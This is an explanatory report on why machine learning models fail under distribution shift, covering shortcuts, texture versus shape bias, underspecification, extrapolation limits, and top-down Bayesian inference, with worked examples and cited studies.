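# Why machine learning systems struggle in situations unlike their training, and top-down inference as a remedy

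## Learning, transfer and the two directions of inference

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It works best when the situations the program meets in use resemble those examples. When they differ, performance often falls, and it can fall even if the program already has the knowledge it needs. Using knowledge from one situation or task in a different one is called transfer, and researchers disagree about how to increase it. Some favour broader training, with examples so varied that little remains unfamiliar. Others think systems also need top-down inference, in which a concept or an expectation guides how the system interprets raw details. The dispute draws on statistics and the psychology of perception, which supply most of its vocabulary.

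### Training and testing on examples

A typical model today is an artificial neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network to name the object in a photograph, the training procedure runs it on a photograph, compares the output with a label that a person supplied, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. After many such shifts, the developers freeze the parameters and put the network to use.

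The photographs came from particular websites and particular years, and most were taken in good light. Statisticians describe such a source by a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of example occurs in it. The distribution behind the training examples is called the training distribution. New examples from the same source are in-distribution, and examples from a different source are out-of-distribution. Any difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is a distribution shift.

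A network could score perfectly on its training photographs by memorising them, so developers test it on examples held back from training. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades the usual practice in language processing was to split the data at random into training and test parts. A random split exposes memorising but not reliance on a peculiarity of the source, because the peculiarity runs through both parts. Suppose that every angry customer in a collection of letters typed in capitals. A network that treated capitals as the sign of anger would pass the held-out test but fail on angry letters in lower case. Capitals would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

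High scores on random splits can therefore mislead. The best scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Hupkes and colleagues contrast such gains with several studies in which top-scoring models did worse when the test sentences differed from the training sentences in genre, topic or length.

*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) compares twelve published image-recognition networks on three sets of photographs. The first is the set the networks trained on, from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories of object. The second is ImageNet's own validation set for testing, and the third is 10,000 newer photographs that other researchers collected by the same method. The best network correctly named 95.5% of the training photographs, 79.3% of the validation photographs and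 67.5% of the new ones. AlexNet, the weakest, scored 73.2%, 56.6% and 43.5%.

Many textbooks use "generalisation gap" for the difference between training and test error within one distribution, which here is the drop from 95.5% to 79.3%. This report uses the phrase for the fall from familiar to unfamiliar situations, and the further drop to 67.5% is closer to that meaning. Rohlfs counts both drops as overfitting, or excessive tailoring to the examples at hand. The newer photographs may also have been a little harder, even though they were collected by a matching procedure, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. The networks are old by now, but the further drop is still striking because nobody had set out to make the new photographs different.

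### Four kinds of novelty

A new situation can differ from training in p(*x*), how often each input *x* occurs, in p(*y* | *x*), how likely each answer *y* is to be correct given that input, or in both. Any shift must change at least one of these, because their product is the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers.

In **covariate shift**, only the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes between training and use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

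In a concept shift, p(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input can call for a different answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A model cannot tell which is meant from the phrase alone. One remedy is to add the missing context to the input, as in "mascara review: it doesn't run". The relation between the expanded input and the answer is then the same for both kinds of review, and only the inputs differ.

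Google Flu Trends had the same problem in practice. As Rohlfs recounts, Google announced the service in 2008 to predict flu in the United States from people's searches. It was highly effective at first but got worse over successive flu seasons, as search activity changed and a given pattern of searches no longer indicated the same amount of illness.

**New combinations of familiar parts.** Someone who understands "fry the fish" and "steam the rice" will also understand "steam the fish" on first hearing. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means systematically recombining elements learned earlier to get the right output for new inputs made from them. In terms of probabilities, new combinations are usually another case of a change in the distribution of inputs. They deserve separate treatment because their number grows so quickly. A thousand verbs and a thousand nouns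 make a million pairs, and a training set may contain only a small fraction of them.

A task can change even when the inputs stay the same. An office worker who has sorted letters by whether the customer is pleased may now have to flag the abusive ones, and a letter that was "negative" for the old task can be "positive" for the new one. Developers once had to retrain a model or add parameters to it to handle such a change. A large language model can often do the new task from a written instruction, perhaps with a few examples, without any change to its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning.

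Real cases mix these kinds, and researchers use different terms for them. Hupkes and colleagues prefer "label shift" for the mascara case, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for the appearance of classes that were absent from training. A deeper problem is that the usual measure of a changed relation becomes ill-defined when the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows. If nothing like the new input occurred in training, the training data do not determine an answer for it and contain no earlier answer to compare with the new one. The system's output then depends on assumptions that do not come from the examples.

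### Having knowledge and applying it

A system may fail in a new situation because it lacks the knowledge it needs or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. In *Projection*, Guerin (2021) treats acquiring knowledge and applying it as separate problems. In this account, applying knowledge means recognizing that the present situation belongs to a category one already knows something about.

Psychologists use "generalisation" in much this sense. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, define it as applying existing knowledge to new situations. Their example is a person who has learned the category "sandwich" from paninis and subs. This person confidently classifies their first grilled cheese as a sandwich, but may hesitate over a hot dog. They can see the bread and the sausage, but are unsure whether the concept fits them.

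Guerin borrows an example from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A machine that learns to drive by trial and error, with no prior knowledge, might have to run off a cliff thousands of times before it learned to avoid the edge. Most people learn to drive in about 20 hours without a crash, because they already know a good deal about moving bodies, momentum and friction. From this and similar contrasts, Guerin concluded in 2021, before the current generation of models, that AI systems have knowledge but are "unable to apply it when the situation changes". But the machine in the driving example has no knowledge to apply, so the example shows how much prior knowledge helps a learner, not whether a machine that had such knowledge would use it.

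A related distinction is between learning and inference. Learning changes what a system retains, which in a neural network means its parameters. Inference uses the current parameters, without changing them, to work out an answer for the case at hand. A doctor learns over years at medical school, then uses that knowledge to infer what is wrong with a patient in a ten-minute appointment. In-context learning is a form of inference despite its name, because it changes no parameters. A system that lacks the knowledge it needs has to learn more, but a better inference procedure might be enough if the system already has the knowledge and isn't using it.

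### Two directions of inference

Vision scientists have long argued about what such a procedure looks like. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), who come in roughly equal numbers from the two opposing camps, try to disentangle the terms.

Bottom-up inference goes from raw details to a concept, for instance from patches of light and dark to edges, from edges to shapes, and from shapes to "face". A feedforward network does this in a single pass from input to output. The best argument that much of human vision works similarly is that people can classify a photograph within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth.

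In top-down inference, a candidate concept or an expectation influences how the details are interpreted. Guerin gives the example of a face in a badly lit photograph, where a dark smudge that is ambiguous on its own is recognisable as a mouth from its position relative to the eyes and nose. Projection, the mechanism in Guerin's title, is the kind of top-down inference in which a description of a concept's parts and their relations determines which pieces of data count as those parts. The two directions can also alternate. A few smudges suggest a face, the idea of a face suggests where a mouth should be, and something mouth-like in that place strengthens the case for a face. Iterative inference repeats these steps until the interpretation stops changing.

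Whether a model is discriminative or generative depends on what it represents, not on the route signals take through it. Peters and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy world in which a graphics program draws either a real bear or a teddy bear at some distance from the viewer. A large bear far away and a small teddy close by can produce much the same image. A discriminative model maps the image directly to a classification, so it represents only p(concept | data). A generative model describes how the image could have come about, by representing how probable the image would be for each kind of bear at each size and distance, and how common each of those possibilities is. Recognising anything with a generative model requires running it in reverse to find the causes that best account for the image, which is often slow and sometimes intractable.

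A generative model should provide some protection against distribution shift. When a person walks from a room into the street, the kind of light source changes, but the physics of how light and surfaces form an image does not. A model that stores the physics separately from how often each kind of light source occurs needs to update only those frequencies. A model that maps images directly to labels mixes the two, so more of it may have to change. This argument is theoretical, and it holds only to the extent that the generative model has captured the physics correctly.

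Peters and colleagues warn against confusing the distinction between discriminative and generative models with the distinction between feedforward networks and networks with feedback. A discriminative network can contain loops, and a feedforward network can in principle approximately invert a generative model in one pass. Feedback in a brain or a program is therefore weak evidence for a generative model. A generative model also doesn't have to produce pictures or text, as the phrase "generative AI" might suggest. A hybrid model can make a fast bottom-up guess, then refine it with slower generative steps if the image is ambiguous or the situation is new.

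### Bayes' rule and the ambiguous B

Probability theory has a standard rule for combining the evidence of the details with the expectation that a context supplies. Bayes' rule, in the form most useful here, reads:

p(concept | data) ∝ p(data | concept) p(concept)

The prior, p(concept), is the probability of the concept before one looks at the data. The likelihood, p(data | concept), measures how well the data fit the concept. Multiplying the two gives each concept a score. The posterior, p(concept | data), is proportional to (∝) this score, and is calculated by dividing the score by the sum of all the concepts' scores.

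A handwritten shape could be the letter B or the number 13 if a small gap separates the upright stroke from the curves. Suppose the shape fits both readings equally well, with a likelihood of 0.5 under each (only the ratio matters). It stands between an A and a C, and this context gives B a prior of 0.9 and 13 a prior of 0.1. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for 13. Dividing the result for B by the sum of the two gives B a posterior of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the same shape stands between a 12 and a 14, the priors swap and 13 has the posterior of 0.9. The reader has learned nothing new about letters or numbers between the two readings, because the context only changes which existing knowledge applies.

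Clear evidence can outweigh context. If the writer closes the gap, so that the shape has a likelihood of 0.99 under B and 0.01 under 13, then even between 12 and 14 the scores are 0.099 for B and 0.009 for 13, which gives B a probability of about 0.92. Seriès and Seitz (2013) make the general point in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* that the more uncertain the data, the more the prior influences the interpretation. They also distinguish structural expectations, such as the lifelong assumption that light comes from above, from contextual ones, which an instruction or a neighbouring object can change in a moment. The prior of 0.9 in the example is contextual.

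The figure goes back to the psychologists Bruner and Minturn, according to *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* (Mozhdehfarahbakhsh, Hecker and colleagues, 2024). People do read it roughly as the arithmetic suggests. In *B or 13?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, 60 participants classified the ambiguous shape next to letters or numbers. The neighbours biased their answers even when masked from conscious view, though by less. Seeing a character just beforehand evidently doesn't have the same effect as seeing others around it. Mozhdehfarahbakhsh and colleagues showed 21 people a clear S or a clear 8 and, a moment later, a shape that could be either. They found no consistent bias across the group, since some participants tended to see the same character again and others the opposite one.

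AI models that take both images and text also respond to context, though not always as people do. Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, blended the Japanese characters for *so* and *n* into a shape that people read as *n* about half the time. When shown the shape alone ten times, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 never answered *n*, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered *n* in about 40% of trials. Newer models have since replaced both. Inside words that call for *n*, such as the Japanese for "wine", both models mostly chose *n*. In words that call for *so* and contain no other clear example of either character, GPT-5.1 leaned slightly towards *n*. Bayes' rule would predict *so*, because both the word and the model's reading of the shape alone favoured it. The question format may have contributed to this result, because the models picked whole words in one task and single characters in the other.

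In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) report a closer match to the rule. They gave small open models the famous drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question made "rabbit" much more probable. When the picture plainly showed only a duck, the same hint had almost no effect, just as a one-sided likelihood overrules a prior. Yet in these models a separate image network processes the drawing before it is combined with the words, so the hint changed the model's report but not that first reading of the lines. The models also had no built-in, explicit account of how ducks and rabbits give rise to drawings. A network that learned to map pictures and questions to text can therefore give answers that fit Bayes' rule without such an account.

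## Why a model that does well in training can fail elsewhere

Training adjusts a network to lower one quantity, its average error on the training examples. A low average error is strong evidence that the network will do well on new examples from the same source, but much weaker evidence about examples from elsewhere, for several largely separate reasons.

### What a low average error guarantees

A standard result in learning theory is that if a learner chooses from a limited range of rules and has enough independent examples from a fixed distribution, each rule's error on those examples will be close to its error on the whole distribution. Large networks choose from such a wide range of rules that this guarantee is often too weak to be useful, so developers rely on held-out examples instead. Both methods estimate average error on one distribution, which can be low even if the model always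 fails on rare cases. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, but it would lose much more outside a hospital, where wheelchairs are more common.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives a change of distribution. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the email of existing users (the source) and now has to serve a new user (the target). For any classifier *h* that the learner could have chosen, and leaving out a correction for limited samples, they proved that:

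ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the two collections of email differ in ways this type of classifier can detect. Any two classifiers the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of source email and some fraction of target email. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the one for which that sum is lowest.

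The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier. On the target, the error rate of *h* is at most that classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. The disagreement rate is higher on the target than on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a half-divergence of 10 percentage points and a λ of 3%, the new user would see an error rate of at most 15%.

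Developers can estimate the source error and the divergence in advance. Estimating the divergence doesn't require labels, because two classifiers can disagree about an email whether or not anyone knows the right answer. But λ includes errors on the target, so estimating it requires correct answers from the target. Suppose a new user receives the same mix of email as existing users, but regards the 30% that are newsletters as spam, while existing users want them. The divergence is zero, but any classifier must be wrong about each newsletter for either the new user or the existing users, so λ is at least 30%. Developers couldn't discover this from unlabelled email, however much they had. If they had enough labelled email from the new user to measure λ, they could test the filter on that email directly.

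Ben-David and colleagues therefore have to assume that some classifier does well in both settings. This assumption is reasonable when people mostly agree about what counts as spam, but false under a concept shift as large as the one in the newsletter case.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail when a good joint classifier exists, because training selected a different one. For example, a network might have to tell cows from camels in photographs. In the training images, the background (grass or sand) agrees with the label 95% of the time. The animal's shape agrees 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. A rule that uses only the background makes half as many training errors as a rule that uses only the shape, so minimising average error favours the background. The network is then tested on photographs of cows on beaches and camels in green zoo enclosures, where the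 background agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The background rule scores 10%, far worse than random guessing, while the shape rule still scores 90%.

Using both cues wouldn't help. When they conflict in a training image, the background gives odds of 19 to 1 for its answer and the shape gives 9 to 1 for the other, so if their errors are independent, the background is right about twice as often. A network that weighed both cues perfectly would therefore give the same answers as one that ignored shape. It could represent the shapes of cows and camels and still call a cow on a beach a camel.

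Ben-David's bound limits how large the background rule's error on the new images can be. If the learner can choose only between the two rules, half the divergence is the difference between how often they disagree on the new images (82%) and on the training images (14%), which is 68 percentage points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error on the two sets of images, so λ = 10% + 10% = 20%. Adding the background rule's 5% training error gives a bound of 5% + 68% + 20% = 93%, and its actual error is 90%. Unlabelled photographs would have been enough to show that the two rules disagreed much more often on the new images, but not which rule was right.

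*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate rule for the training data would use the ink. In practice the network would see lesions before a doctor had judged them, so the ink would be missing. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove such a shortcut, but changing the data or what the model has to learn might. For instance, a generative classifier has to account for the lesion as well as the ink.

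### Texture and shape

A well-known experiment on shortcuts in image recognition comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four ImageNet-trained networks classified each image into one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period.

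Texture was a good shortcut because ImageNet hardly required anything else. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the patch network on the repainted images, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them followed the shape in 81% of the conflict images. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs under almost every kind of distortion they tried, except blurring.

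The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted images, while the one trained on repainted images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Both had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training data. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that the diversity of training data, alongside scale and architecture, has a large effect on performance in new conditions.

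Later researchers have disputed what the conflict images measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed textures included colour and bits of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples of images that don't separate shape and texture well.

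Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. After they smoothed away much of the texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. After they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% on the shuffled images, so the training caused much of the weakness.

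But shuffling an image may do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage, which they measured by how well a set of hand-designed image features could still separate the categories after each change. They then compared blurring with smooth warping at matching levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested, the same broad type as ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape. However, changes that do equal damage to hand-designed features may not remove equal amounts of the information a network could use.

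The experiments also measure different things. Conflict images show which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while removing information shows how much it depends on each cue in ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues note that a network can encode shape in its middle layers even when shape doesn't decide its final answer. The retraining result still holds, because the same architecture classified the same conflict images differently after training on different data.

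### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different places. A shortcut that is the best rule for the training data doesn't explain this, because all the networks should adopt it and fail in the same places. They call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. Even if one of those models would also do well elsewhere, nothing in the procedure selects it.

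Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, but with the first pair the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. The forecast therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

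Large networks have far more freedom than this two-parameter model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters, among other things. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies' standard test scores did little to predict which would do better on the altered images.

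The copies all scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, but any two of them gave different answers for about half of the images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same categories, they differed on about a quarter.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The versions behaved much alike on images from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their accuracy varied more, and two versions whose stated probabilities had matched the true rates of disease almost equally well now differed markedly. A hospital choosing between those two by their scores on the usual test images could not have foreseen this difference.

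Even so, underspecification explains only part of the problem in these experiments. On the pixelated images, the copies of ResNet-50 lost an average of 56 percentage points of accuracy, and they differed by only a few points around that average. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, varying the seed explores only a small fraction of the models that would fit the data equally well, so the true ambiguity may be larger. But even the best of the 50 copies failed on most pixelated images.

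### Past the edge of the data

A network's form determines how it behaves beyond the range of its training data. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, after which their output rises in a straight line. With a single input, adding these units together produces a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The network can approximate a curve with many short segments, but beyond the last bend no more units switch, so the final segment continues forever.

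*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network fitted to *x*² on the interval from −3 to 3. The slope of *x*² at 3 is 6, so a network that fits well near that edge continues past it as roughly the line 6*x* − 9. The gap between the curve and this line is *x*² − (6*x* − 9) = (*x* − 3)². The error is 0.01 at *x* = 3.1, but at *x* = 6 the line gives 27 instead of 36, and at *x* = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100.

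More data from inside the interval don't change this. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network put its bends in better places, but the new points gave no information about the curve beyond 3. Other kinds of unit lead to other mistakes. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network of GELU units, which are smooth and common in language models, eventually grew in a straight line in both directions. At *x* = 200 it was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

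The same networks can extrapolate very well when the target function suits them. The function |*x*|, which is *x* without its sign, consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A network of piecewise-linear units trained on an interval around zero can learn both lines and extend them correctly to any distance. But the training data must include the bend. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function has no information about where the other bends are.

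These runaway errors are typical of networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs. Classifiers can't diverge this way because their output probabilities must add up to one. Rocha and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues found a different tendency in networks with many inputs. As the inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of these networks tend to drift towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. Such an answer looks more plausible than a runaway line, so it is harder to spot.

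### Whether almost everything is extrapolation

It is easy to tell when a new point lies beyond the training data if a model has one input, but harder if it has thousands. The distinction between points within the data and points beyond it is central to a long-running debate about neural networks. Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that networks generalise well when they interpolate between known examples but badly when they have to extrapolate beyond them. His evidence included a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when experimenters moved the paddle to a different height. He also cited a test of sixteen question-answering models, whose average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence into each passage.

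*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies the usual geometric definition of interpolation literally. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and as extrapolation otherwise. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a known theorem shows that about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points are needed before a new point will probably fall inside the hull. That is about 50 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. Even a 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

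Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues tested them too. They randomly picked some of the 512 internal features that a trained network computes from ImageNet photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. By this definition, networks extrapolate in practically every case where they recognize an image correctly, so the claim that they can only interpolate is false.

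*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes a similar observation and explains it by noting that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary.

The mathematics is sound, but the hull may not capture what people mean by lying between known examples. If a thousand training points are spaced around a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours lies outside the hull, because the hull is a polygon whose straight sides cut just inside the curve. People would still say the new point lies between its neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that membership of the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. How far a point lies outside the hull may be more informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull of the training images, but calls the extrapolation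 "significant yet limited".

The result shows that lying outside the hull of the training data can't by itself explain why a model fails, but it doesn't offer another explanation. A new ImageNet photograph and its pixelated copy can both lie outside the hull, yet ResNet-50 usually recognises only the original. Marcus's examples of failure still stand, but calling them extrapolation doesn't explain them unless we can also say which differences from the training data matter.

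### Whether a model must compute the true mechanism

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues argued that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent to the underlying data-generating mechanism". They mean that the parts of the representation, and the operations that combine them, match those of the mechanism for every permitted input. If the data were produced by squaring *x*, a formula that squares *x* meets the condition, but a chain of straight segments doesn't, however closely it follows the curve between −3 and 3.

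Training adjusts a model to agree with its target only where there are data. Elsewhere nothing has forced them to agree, so they will continue to agree only if the model has the same structure as the target. The best evidence for this is the contrast between |*x*| and *x*². Even when the network, training method and amount of data are the same, extrapolation is correct only for the target that the network can represent exactly.

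Rocha and colleagues extend the argument from curves to relations. Some systems learn about families by fitting a list of numbers to each person, and adjusting the numbers until they are consistent with the known parents and grandparents. Such a system has nothing to work with when it meets a new family, because it has no fitted numbers for those people. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies to anyone. (A language model may also have learned a fact in one form and fail to use it in another, which is a different problem.)

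Exactness also helps in long chains of steps because it leaves no small errors to accumulate. If each step introduces an error of 0.0001 and doubles any error it receives, the total error can reach about 105 after 20 steps.

They also ran an experiment with the function sin(*x*² + *y*²), which ripples outwards in rings. The training data were 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas recovered the function exactly. Because the ripples repeat, this formula links 56.3% of the distant test points to values already covered in training, and its error on them was practically zero. Six neural networks working together had an average error of 4.43 on the same points, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The search had an advantage because the researchers had included sine in its list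 of operations. When they removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula. The experiment therefore shows how useful the right structure is once a system has it, but not how a system could find that structure without help.

The weakest premise is that generalising means being exactly right. Rocha and colleagues write that their criterion isn't about accuracy, and that high accuracy on new cases wouldn't refute it. The claim that only the correct mechanism generalises is close to true by definition if generalising requires exact agreement at any distance from the data, but it is false if generalising means being right often enough to be useful. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images had the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, though nobody supposes that it had computed the process by which the world produces them. Even the line 6*x* − 9 approximates *x*² well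 for a short distance beyond 3.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and list results that would count against it. One would be evidence that, for a mechanism the model can't represent exactly, performance outside the training distribution keeps improving with more data. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) proved a very similar result in the same month, in *Into the danger zone*. They studied holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values in the surrounding region. Many equations in physics and engineering have solutions that depend on their inputs in this way. If such a function is smooth enough, the error of a suitable fitted polynomial or neural network shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, even when all the test points lie outside the training region.

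Some bounds on a model's error, such as Ben-David's, add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. The penalty stays the same however much training data there is, so these bounds can't show that more data will keep reducing the error on unfamiliar inputs. Adcock and colleagues describe such bounds as very pessimistic for large shifts. They trained an ordinary network to predict the weight of an aircraft wing from its design, and a more specialised one to predict the motion of a fluid. In both cases, the error on inputs well outside the training region fell steadily with more data, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs.

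The theorem's limits leave part of the criterion intact. It covers only a bounded region around the training data, while a correct formula has no such limit. It also applies to the best-fitting network in a specially constructed family whose members grow with the amount of data, and ordinary training may not find one as good. The smoothness it requires rises steeply as the region widens. At one of the convergence rates it covers, doubling the region's width in every direction requires about 18 times as much smoothness as widening it by a tenth. Within those limits, an approximation can be good enough without matching the mechanism. But the theorem doesn't help with a cow on a beach, because changing the background isn't like moving further along a smooth curve.

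## How large the gap is now, and what has narrowed it

By the end of 2026, the best models matched or beat people at recognising objects in some strangely altered images, but robots still often failed at simple tasks once their surroundings changed. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) states the common view that people cope well with noise, distribution shifts and unfamiliar data, while systems that learn statistically struggle outside their training distribution. The image results show that this is no longer true in every case.

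Comparing how well people and networks generalise is inherently difficult because nobody knows what a person's training distribution is. An image that is new to a network may resemble thousands that an adult has seen. Madan adds that researchers still dispute how far people generalise beyond their experience.

### Recognising altered images

Better networks tend to score higher on ordinary and altered images alike, so a high score on altered images may only show that a network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness. They plotted many networks' accuracy on a standard test against their accuracy on a shifted one, and found that the points lay close to a line. If β is the accuracy that this line predicts, a network's effective robustness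 is:

ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

A rough version of the line runs through the scores that Rohlfs reported for AlexNet and the best network. On that line, a network that scores 76.2% on ImageNet's validation set would score 64.2% on the newer photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported two models with that validation score. ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, scored 64.3% on the newer photographs, so its effective robustness was about zero. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 70.1%, about six points above the line. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

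But the web is full of sketches and of blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore used alterations that were unlikely to appear in training images taken from the web. They rebuilt pictures from tiles that were themselves small photographs, broke them into bent vertical lines, shifted strips of them sideways, covered them with stickers or geometric shapes, and brightened and darkened alternate squares. Nineteen people sorted the altered images into 16 categories after seeing each one for 2.5 seconds, and 58 models did the same task.

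The best model was far ahead of the best person with stickers, geometric shapes and brightness grids. They were roughly level with the other three alterations, although people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on tests of this kind.

Li and colleagues chose the best model separately for each condition, so different models may have been best in different conditions. A large network pre-trained with CLIP's method correctly named 99.8% of the unaltered images and 88.2% of those with brightness grids, but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After extra training on altered images, its score with stickers rose to 67.4%. The images therefore contained usable information that the network hadn't been using, though some of what it learned to use may have been specific to the alteration.

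Equal accuracy can also hide different methods. Error consistency, written κ, measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for models and people, and suspect that the models drew on the background as well as the object.

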